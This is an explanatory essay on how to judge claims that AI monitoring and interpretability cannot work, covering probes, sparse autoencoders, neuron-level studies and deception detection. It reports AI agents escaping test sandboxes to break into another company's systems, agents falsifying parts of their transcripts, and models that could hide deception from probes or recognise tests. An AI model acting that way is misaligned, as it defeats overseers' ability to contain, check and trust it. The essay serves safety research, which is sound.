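# How reliable are expert claims that AI oversight or interpretability is infeasible?

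## What it means to call AI oversight infeasible

AI oversight means finding out what an AI system is doing and correcting it when it goes wrong. People do part of this work themselves and leave the rest to tools they trust, which now include other AI systems. Oversight has become more necessary as companies use AI models as agents, which run code, browse the web and change files for long stretches with little human involvement. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that such agents will always behave as intended.

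Some experts think that oversight of advanced AI cannot succeed. They argue that nobody will ever understand these systems from the inside, that no monitor will reliably catch a deceptive one, or that people cannot supervise something more capable than themselves. Each of these is an infeasibility claim, meaning a claim that a goal is out of reach, either forever or by the time people need it. To judge whether such a claim is reliable, we first have to know what it rules out, because "infeasible" can mean several different things.

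### What there is to look at

Today's leading AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units, which engineers call neurons because brain cells loosely inspired them. Each neuron takes in numbers, multiplies each one by the strength of the connection it arrived through, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

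a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where the w's are the connection strengths, or weights, b is a constant, and f might be a function that replaces negative sums with zero. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. A model's activations are all the numbers of this kind that it computes while processing one input.

Developers train a neural network instead of choosing its weights by hand. They feed it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its connections whenever it makes a mistake (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), notes that developers therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can have full access to a model, including an exact record of every weight and activation, and still be unable to explain what those numbers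 mean.

Many recent models also produce a chain of thought, which is reasoning text they write before they answer or act. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered immediately gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the riddle's lines and chose the coffee bean. A reader of that text can see which options came up and why the model rejected the others. The text may not contain all of the model's reasoning, though. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that a larger model has more opportunity to reason in its activations, where no words appear.

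Monitoring means checking a system's actions, written reasoning or internal activity while it runs. Black-box monitoring uses only the model's output, including its chain of thought. White-box monitoring also uses the model's activations. The simplest white-box tool is the linear probe. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a toy network of three neurons. A researcher records the activations while the model processes many texts about cats, then averages them to get a direction, say [0.8, 0, 0.35]. The probe measures how closely new activations match that direction, on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is no relation. Activations of [0.7, 0.1, 0.3] score 0.99, so the model is probably processing something about cats, while activations of [0.1, 0.9, 0] score 0.10.

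Such a probe can be useful even if it reveals very little about how the model would handle a hard question in veterinary medicine. Interpretability research tries to explain that kind of behaviour from the model's internal workings. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the network into parts and the steps they carry out. An argument against monitoring is not automatically an argument against interpretability, or vice versa, because a monitor can work without an explanation, and a correct explanation may take too long to produce to be useful for monitoring.

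In its strictest form, human supervision means that a person reviews and approves each action before the system carries it out. Few organisations could do this for agents that take thousands of actions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that developers run internally. People may therefore be able to check an agent's work with trustworthy tools even if they cannot do so unaided.

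UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. OpenAI adds that monitorability depends on both the monitor and the agent. A more capable monitor can raise it, and an agent with less legible reasoning can lower it. Calling a system "unmonitorable" therefore involves an assumption about the monitor as well as the system.

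### Five strengths of "infeasible"

An engineer who says "We will never understand these models" could mean any of five things, and whether the claim is true depends on which one.

The engineer's sentence might mean that someone has proved understanding impossible. Such a proof would show that no method, present or future, can reach the goal under stated assumptions. Computer science has theorems of this kind, which show that some questions about programs are undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers them correctly in every case. But a theorem about all possible programs does not establish that one particular network is impossible to understand. A fixed network that reads inputs of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could list its response to each. Read this way, the engineer's sentence claims much more than the theorem supports.

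A model that reads just 100 word-pieces, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 10^470 possible inputs, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Listing the model's response to every input is computationally intractable, meaning that a method exists but needs more steps than any computer could take. If "understanding" a model means knowing what it will do in every situation, then understanding it is infeasible. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges a similar limit in testing. Nobody can put a model in every possible environment, so the company relies on proxies. But people rarely use "understanding" to mean knowing every case. Physicists understand a gas without following each molecule, because a short description covers an enormous number of cases. Whether such descriptions exist for neural networks is an open question, and the number of possible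 inputs does not answer it.

The engineer might mean, more modestly, that no known method can achieve the goal. This is the easiest version to defend. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's ..." (quoted in Henry, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, 2026). Both statements are about current methods, and concluding from them that the goal will never be achieved takes an additional argument, which is often missing.

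"Infeasible" can also mean too costly or too late. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) complain that nobody is building the infrastructure fast enough. The second sentence of the title shows that the "can't" is not absolute. Logging every step an agent takes is expensive, the records are scattered among companies that do not share them, and Anthropic found that one kind of real-time check on a model's outputs can raise running costs by over 20%. Money and time could change all of this. Similarly, our engineer might expect researchers to explain each model only after its developer has replaced it with a newer one. That could easily turn out true, but anyone who claims it needs to name a date.

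Finally, calling a goal infeasible can mean that it is possible but can't be achieved reliably enough to depend on. In this case, the engineer accepts that researchers will explain a good deal but denies that anyone should rely heavily on the explanations. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, makes a similar point about monitoring. It recommends reading models' written reasoning but acknowledges that this method, like every other known one, misses some misbehaviour.

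The risk that remains under a monitor depends on how operators respond to its alarms as well as on its error rate. Suppose a monitor catches 99 of every 100 sabotage attempts, each independently of the others. If operators shut an agent down at the first alarm, its first attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. If they only block the attempt and let the agent continue, the same monitor leaves a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. Operators must also handle false alarms. If their agents take a million harmless actions a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 10,000 mistaken alerts. Operators can use such calculations to estimate the effects of a given error rate, but not to decide which effects are tolerable. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, on arms control, treats the amount of residual uncertainty a government accepts as a political judgment.

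A person can consistently accept a weaker infeasibility claim and reject a stronger one. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) rejects the view that interpretability "cannot be achieved in any meaningful sense". Potts argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. This is a reason to try, but it does not show that a usable explanation exists. Potts largely agrees with sceptics on the weaker claim that interpretability is not helping to make AI safer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively, engineers noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part. Potts recommends assessing each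 claim separately, which seems right.

### Scoring a claim

Checking a claim against later events requires seven pieces of information: who made it, when, the exact goal they called infeasible, the level of reliability they had in mind, the deadline, the reason they gave, and the outcome. The first six come from the claimant and must be settled before anyone looks at the outcome, because otherwise it is too easy to adjust the goal to fit the result. The outcome is scored as refuted, held so far, or too vague to score.

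A recent dispute shows why the entries matter. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry, the physicist Barak Shoshany said at a university event that the incident had "disproven" containment and monitoring. Henry drew a different lesson. OpenAI's report on the breach says the company's current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running at the time.

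monika_j and Hobbhahn provide the distinction that this argument needs. They divide "monitoring works" into six claims that evaluators can test separately. One is coverage: monitors are running wherever the developer uses its agents. Another is capability: the monitors would detect a rogue agent if there were one. The July incident refutes a claim of coverage at OpenAI and leaves capability untested. The sceptic does keep something, since OpenAI's "would have" is a company's account of its own tool. METR, an outside evaluator that examined the agents' transcripts, found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated.

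Shoshany's remark, at least as Henry reports it, leaves several of the entries blank. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026 by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI, makes a forecast that fills in nearly all of them.

| Entry | Shoshany, as reported by Henry | Taylor and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight* |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A physicist | Researchers at UK AISI |
| When | By November 2026 | May 2026 |
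| Goal denied | Containing and monitoring AI agents | Keeping current oversight intact without new intervention |
| Reliability | Not stated | Damage to each oversight channel, graded from low to extremely high |
| Deadline | None | Before AI fully automates AI research and development |
| Reason | The July break-in | 25 expert interviews, a literature review and more than twenty ways for oversight to degrade |
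| Outcome | Too vague to score | Held so far |

According to the forecast, current oversight works tolerably well but is likely to erode unless someone acts. This is a weaker claim than impossibility, but a more useful one, because the forecast defines "likely" as a 55–75% chance that a given problem reaches the stated severity before the deadline. Only a set of cases can refute such a probability. If twenty problems had been rated "likely", for example, about 11 to 15 of them should reach that severity in time. The deadline has not arrived, but by December the follow-up from Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found that many of the properties monitoring depends on were weakening, some of them faster than expected.

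A claim that nobody will ever do X covers every future year, so a single success refutes it. Twenty years of failure rule out success in those years, but not in later ones. Only a proof could confirm the claim, and it would do so without any waiting. Until there is a proof, the claim can be rated no higher than "held so far", however long it has stood. A long record of failure is still evidence for the claim. How much it should persuade a reader depends on how hard people tried, and on base rates and likelihood ratios. Twenty years of failure by well-funded teams are much stronger evidence than twenty years in which nobody tried.

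Claims that AI oversight or interpretability will never work are hard to refute in practice. A single success would be enough, but it has to achieve the specific goal the claimant said was impossible. If someone says that interpretability cannot work "in any meaningful sense", they can dismiss any result as not meaningful.

Claims that oversight is infeasible are hardest to judge when oversight partly works. In December 2025 OpenAI published 13 evaluations, across 24 test environments, of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour. Reading the chain of thought worked substantially better than reading actions and final answers alone in almost every setting, and the company judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Monitorability was very low on one task, which tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user. An optimist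 could cite the general result as evidence that monitoring works, while a pessimist could cite that one task, or the words "not perfectly", as evidence that the warnings were right. Both would be describing the data correctly. For them to have a real disagreement, one of them would have had to specify beforehand what share of misbehaviour a monitor must catch, on which tasks, and with how many false alarms.

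## The claim that neural networks cannot be understood

In a 2018 interview, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, explained why it is so hard to say how a network reaches a decision. A network can correctly report whether a photograph shows a pedestrian. If there were any simple rules for telling, Hinton said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field and chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, made a broader claim at a Future of Life Institute talk in October 2024. He said that people will probably never interpret what happens inside neural networks, for fundamental reasons, although they may find some interesting clues. The Spanish technology site Xataka reports the remark in *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender*. Bengio hoped instead for AI that reaches its answers through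 steps people can interpret.

Hinton's remark rules out a short rule but not a long explanation. Bengio's rules out far more, but its exception for clues makes it hard to test, because a sceptic could call almost any finding a clue. Xataka's report also doesn't explain what the fundamental reasons are. One may be that finding certain circuits (sets of connected neurons that carry out a task) can take impractically many steps, as a group of proofs shows.

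Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a fuller argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary for AI Frontiers that also quotes Hinton's remark. They give four reasons for a narrower claim than Bengio's, that reverse-engineering a network from its neurons upward will probably fail.

### Four reasons to expect failure

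Hendrycks and Hiscott first argue that AI models are complex systems, which have huge numbers of parts joined by weak, nonlinear connections, and properties that no small group of those parts has. Experts on other complex systems rarely work from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by following air molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up what individual brain cells contribute. AI models often still behave much the same after engineers remove whole layers, which suggests that we can learn less from the individual parts than from how they are organised.

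Potts replies that people built these networks and can observe them completely. This removes one obstacle, because a researcher can record every activation, switch off one neuron and run the same input again, which no neuroscientist can do with a living brain. But a meteorologist who knew the position of every molecule would still want to describe the weather in terms of pressure and temperature. A better reply is that the analogy assumes neurons are like molecules. Nitrogen molecules are interchangeable, so describing one teaches us nothing about the weather. Training gives each neuron its own weights, so a neuron might have its own function, as an organ does, and researchers can only find out by studying the neurons.

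The next problem is the size of the models. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can keep roughly a paragraph in mind, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be about a billion times smaller than the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if such an explanation existed, engineers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

This argument is convincing against a one-paragraph account of a whole model. But lawyers and programmers work with legal codes and operating systems that are too large to keep in mind, by looking up the part they need. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 307,200 neurons. Describing each one in twenty words would take about six million words, or some sixty long books. A researcher or an AI agent could search those descriptions without reading them all. A particular decision may also have a short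 explanation even if the rule that covers every decision is very long.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation short enough to use will leave out edge cases, because much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations that no simple rule covers. Those situations are often the dangerous ones. This objection is harder to answer. An explanation sixty volumes long can cover more exceptions than a paragraph can, but nobody can be sure that it includes the one that matters. The objection counts heavily against using an explanation as a guarantee, but much less against using one to find faults, as doctors do with their incomplete knowledge of the body.

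Hendrycks and Hiscott's last reason is the record of interpretability research, whose returns they call "roughly nonexistent". Researchers produced images of what activates a neuron, but many were too strange to interpret. They also mapped the parts of a picture that supposedly drove a network's decision, but some of the maps barely changed when other researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2021 a group found a neat pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of BERT, a language model, but the pattern vanished when they used another collection of text. A DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), did one task. The group of neurons the team identified did worse at the task when its format changed slightly.

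Potts disagrees that interpretability has achieved little. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used an interpretability method to find an image classifier that beat its rivals, and the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism that helps language models continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of model. Both examples improved performance rather than safety, and on safety Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. A decade of disappointing results is good evidence against the methods that researchers tried, but weaker evidence against new ones.

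Hendrycks and Hiscott are not pessimistic about understanding neural networks in general. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons, much as a linear probe does, and strengthens or weakens a pattern to change the model's behaviour. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack, and to remove dangerous knowledge. The last claim calls for some caution. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that others had trained to forget hacking knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining individual neurons helped to show how.

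### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

For years most interpretability researchers agreed with Hendrycks and Hiscott about neurons, though not about the conclusion. The researchers' best-known example came from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described one of its neurons, 4e:55, which fired for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. Someone who sees 4e:55 fire cannot tell from that alone whether the network has detected a cat or a car.

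Language models looked harder to understand. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted from the explanation alone how strongly the neuron would fire on each piece of a text, and the researchers compared the predictions with the real activations. Even by their most generous measure, they could count only 1.7% of the neurons as interpretable, or about 5,200 of the 307,200. In the same year Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

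The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates it with two neurons that represent five concepts. Activations of 0.5 and 0 mean "dog", and activations of 1 and 0.5 mean "apple". A dog and a heart in the same text might add up to something that looks like an apple, but this does little harm if the overlapping concepts rarely occur together. If superposition is the right explanation, the concepts that share a neuron may have nothing in common, and studying single neurons is mostly a waste of time.

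### How sparse autoencoders work

Researchers therefore tried to undo the overlap with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to split a model's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppose a layer uses two neurons to represent three concepts. A dog produces the activations [1, 0], an apple [0, 1] and a heart [0.6, 0.8]. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first fires for dogs and hearts and the second for apples and hearts.

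The autoencoder has a separate feature for each concept. It multiplies the activations by the concept's own pair of numbers, adds the products to get a score s, and computes the feature's value as

f = max(0, 5(s − 0.8))

For the heart's activations, the scores are 0.6 for "dog", 0.8 for "apple" and 1 for "heart". The formula turns these into 0, 0 and 1, so only the heart feature is active. To reconstruct the activations, the autoencoder multiplies each feature's value by its pair of numbers, which recovers [0.6, 0.8] exactly.

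Nobody gives the autoencoder these directions, or the 5 and the 0.8. It finds such numbers in training, by making the following quantity as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

Here x stands for the real activations and x̂ for the rebuilt ones. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises active features, with λ setting the strength of the second penalty. An autoencoder could also rebuild the heart without error as 0.6 of the dog feature plus 0.8 of the apple feature. But those activations add up to 1.4, compared with 1 for a single heart feature, so training favours a separate feature for hearts. After training, people or AI systems label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

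The toy example also shows how the method can fail. If a text contained 0.6 of a dog and 0.8 of an apple, the autoencoder would represent it as a heart. A dog and an apple at full strength, [1, 1], would activate all three features, and the autoencoder would reconstruct them as [2.8, 3.4]. Real autoencoders have many more features and are usually more accurate, but they still make errors. L also doesn't require the features to be the ones the model uses.

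According to AI Frontiers, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline, a linear probe, at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. A probe has an advantage on this task because it needs only one direction and learns it from labelled examples, while an autoencoder has to find thousands of directions without labels showing which one matters.

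In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team stopped treating complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and adopted what it called pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing a safety problem, finding a task on which to measure progress, and using whichever method works best. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar shift a year later. Both teams judged that other work would produce useful results sooner for the effort, and neither declared the old goal impossible.

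### Cammarata's second look

On 15 October 2026 Cammarata, who had moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. It disputes much of this history, including Cammarata's own part in it, and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the field's main examples and that researchers can study neurons directly.

The essay returns to neuron 4e:55. Cammarata looked again at the pictures that excite it and noticed that a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle both form a V. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train excite the neuron, while round shapes suppress it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

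This may be a discovery or just a cleverer description, since people with enough imagination can find a common thread in almost any list. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Dean Ball of OpenAI invents a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which come from Italy. Ball means this as encouragement to look harder, but it also shows how easily a determined reader could invent a theme. A label is worth keeping if it predicts cases that nobody used to devise it. The new label, "V shapes", passes at least this test, because it would lead people to expect pool tables and "cats and cars" would not.

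Cammarata makes a similar argument about a circuit that the 2020 paper used to introduce superposition. A car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to store its signal in a set of dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata found that no later layer retrieves it. The Chinese technology site Leiphone explains in *推翻一切！* (2026) that, on the new reading, the neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can include both dogs and cars.

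Cammarata attributes such mixtures to three causes other than superposition: poor tools, network designs that overloaded the later layers, and a process the essay calls recursive generalization. In this process, a neuron starts with one pattern and spreads to neighbouring ones during training. A neuron in a language model might first detect the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last would think the combination arbitrary.

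Cammarata's most direct test of superposition, as reported by Leiphone, was to cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and train the network again from scratch. If networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they run short, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead, each remained understandable but responded to a wider range of features. For instance, one neuron for curves and loops replaced ten that had each detected curves at a different angle. This is good evidence about that layer of an image network, but it doesn't show whether language models react the same way, since they have to represent far more kinds of thing.

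For language models, the essay relies on audits. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata also re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning.

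### From 1.7% to 90%

The AI newsletter thezvi, which praises the essay, warns that these numbers are not an "apples-to-apples" comparison, so they don't show a rise from 1.7% to 90% in three years.

The figures come from different models and are based on different units. Neuron 4e:55, for example, has one pole for V shapes and one for round shapes. Both poles are clean, but the neuron arguably has two functions. If 90% of poles are clean and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons are clean on both sides.

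The GPT-2 XL result avoids the first of these problems, because OpenAI's 2023 project covered the same model. Sampling error is also small, at about four percentage points for a random sample of 500. But the results are hard to compare because the two studies used different criteria. The 2023 project required an explanation to predict a neuron's activations closely, while the 2026 study required a neuron to have one main meaning. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons meeting the 2026 criterion depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing".

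GPT-2 XL has not changed, so the increase must come from better observers, a looser standard, or both. Cammarata stresses the first explanation and Nanda the second. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. The "iy" neuron illustrates the disagreement. Cammarata sees its history as a reason to treat it as one thing, but when it fires, a monitor would still have to determine whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself". Scoring the same 500 neurons by the 2023 method with 2026 tools would show how much of the increase comes from better observers.

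Reactions to the essay depended a good deal on how close people were to the field. One OpenAI employee thought it might become "a major moment in scientific history", whereas Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update". Potts, who had defended interpretability against its critics the year before, called it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The talks don't make the praise from OpenAI wrong, but they mean it didn't come from complete outsiders.

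### The tests that followed

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and promised a technical paper. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 10 November and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model than the one in the essay. The newer model is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it sends each piece of text to only a few of its many groups of neurons.

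To test how many activations the model needs, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what each neuron does when it fires strongly and sorted the results into modes, or distinct roles. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

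Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given a description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is an easy test, since most random text has nothing to do with any given neuron. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the description. The guesses repaired 73% of the damage that any such replacement could repair. This result comes much closer to answering Nanda's complaint about loose definitions than the essay's percentages do, because a vague description would not repair much.

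The 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so it could hide large errors on edge cases. If the original loss was 2, it rose by 0.058. Every prediction might have become very slightly worse, or 99 in 100 might have stayed the same while the loss on the other rose by 5.8, making that prediction much worse. The average therefore doesn't show whether weak activations are unimportant or whether the model uses them to handle exceptions.

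Two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, also found support for the importance of single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B contributes the word "John" both when it fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it fires for the fourth Gospel. It would look polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

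*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), by a pseudonymous group, repeated the test of weak activations on 23 open models, with less encouraging results. The group allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons it needed for each piece of text. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The group had not yet tested the claim about 90% of poles.

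### Scoring three different claims

If "neural networks cannot be understood" means that nothing inside them can be understood, the claim has been refuted. A researcher who knows that 4e:55 detects V shapes can predict what will excite it, and Tigges and colleagues made predictions of this kind for neurons in a large language model. None of the experts named here made so strong a claim. Bengio expected clues, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expected a good deal of progress from studying whole representations.

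The claim could also mean that most parts of a network will never have usable labels. In 2023 the evidence seemed to support this. By December 2026 the evidence was against it, at least if a label is a short description that predicts when a neuron fires strongly. Goodfire's results refute the claim by that standard for the models it studied. If a label also has to cover weak activations, nobody has shown that most neurons can have one. The claim is too vague to score without a stated standard.

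The third possible meaning is that nobody can explain the network as a whole, which has been true so far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models, according to *Media Monitor*. This need not contradict Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know what nearly every part of a network does and still not know why it produced a particular output.

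Nanda's other objection concerns this gap. Nanda suggests in the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects may be harmless by itself but could form part of a plan to take over the world when combined with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, too many for any research team to inspect. But people understand new sentences without a dictionary of every word pair, because words combine in fairly regular ways. If neurons do too, labels for individual neurons will explain much of what the network does. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question.

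The two sides also disagree about what happens as models grow. Cammarata compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle, where each piece placed makes the next easier to place, and thinks the whole may be easier to understand than a chosen part. The results from inneratom-ai suggest that each prediction will involve more and more neurons. Both could be true, since AI agents can label neurons far faster than people. But to refute the sceptics, someone would have to use the labels to predict what a large model does in situations nobody had examined, including rare ones. Cammarata calls the idea that studying neurons might provide most of what is needed "highly speculative".

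## The claim that interpretability cannot reliably detect deception

Researchers might learn to explain most of what a model does and still be unable to say with confidence that it isn't deceiving them. Deception is also the problem they most want interpretability for, because a deceptive model will behave well while people watch. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared testing a model for deceit by its behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but nobody would rely on them. He hoped to examine the model's internal activity instead, which ought to be harder to fake than its words.

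Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, once accepted the argument that interpretability offers a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He rejected it in May 2025 because the argument relies on weaknesses in behavioural tests that interpretability shares. He predicted that without a major breakthrough, neither approach would become highly reliable against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument did not depend on the exact figure.

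### Nanda's argument

Nanda first objects that the tools miss things. Sparse autoencoders make errors, and people misread the features the autoencoders find. Astral Codex Ten adds that different teams mapping the same model reported different results, and that attempts to use such maps for lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Nanda also suspected that models contain a long tail of special-case rules and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Goodfire's later results suggest that more of the model has this cleaner structure than most researchers then expected, but the long tail could be in the weak activations. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the cleaner structure because it is an important capability, in which case even an incomplete map could show it.

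Nanda also objected that the best results came from toy models or outdated ones. This was fair in 2025, but Anthropic has since used interpretability to examine its leading models before releasing them.

The lack of a ground truth is a more lasting problem. Researchers can't independently check what a model believes the way a radiologist can check a scan against a biopsy. They have to judge their tools by substitutes, such as how well a tool reconstructs activations or finds a planted flaw.

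This makes it especially hard to show that a model is not deceptive. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive, and has a scan that catches 60% of deceptive models and gives a false alarm on 5% of honest ones. An alarm is 12 times as likely for a deceptive model as for an honest one, so it raises the chance of deception from 10% to 57%. A clean result lowers it only to about 4.5%. To lower it to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch more than 99% of deceptive models. To be reasonably sure of that rate, the company would have to test the scan on about 350 models known to be deceptive without missing one. Even then, models that researchers make deceptive on purpose may not resemble one that became deceptive by accident. Nanda was accordingly more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

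A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools cannot read them. Developers could accidentally encourage this if they penalise a model in training whenever a probe detects deception, because the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by deceiving in a way the probe doesn't detect.

Nanda thought that behavioural tests had serious flaws too, since models can often tell when someone is testing them. But testers can edit a model's chain of thought so that the model seems to have already concluded that the situation is real, or question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies. Nanda therefore recommended combining imperfect methods, with interpretability as one layer of defence. A probe that needs little compute might check everything, with a monitor that needs more compute used only when the probe detects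 something suspicious.

How much a second layer helps depends on whether it fails on the same occasions as the first. If two monitors each miss a share m of deceptive acts, and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is

m² + r·m(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of deceptive cases and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, together they miss 5.5%. An interpretability tool can therefore be valuable even if it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, as long as it makes different mistakes.

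These premises amount to a forecast about research. Nanda acknowledged this, calling the claim very strong and expressing limited confidence in it. Nanda also made an exception for research done by AI, because thousands of years' worth of expert work might happen in a data centre before superintelligence arrives, and Nanda did not feel able to predict the results. The exception matters more now than in 2025, because AI agents already do much of the labelling in interpretability studies.

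### A harsher critique from 2023

Nanda had published a list of twenty ways interpretability might make AI safer. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 post, rejected most of them and called auditing a model for deception "out of reach". Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only levels seven and eight would help against deception, and the post put the field at level two.

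One plan it criticised was to list every feature in a model and look for dangerous ones. A feature that detects guns might belong to a model that would use one or to a model that recognises them in photographs, so even a complete list of features might miss the danger. Nanda's later example of pointed objects and socks makes the same point.

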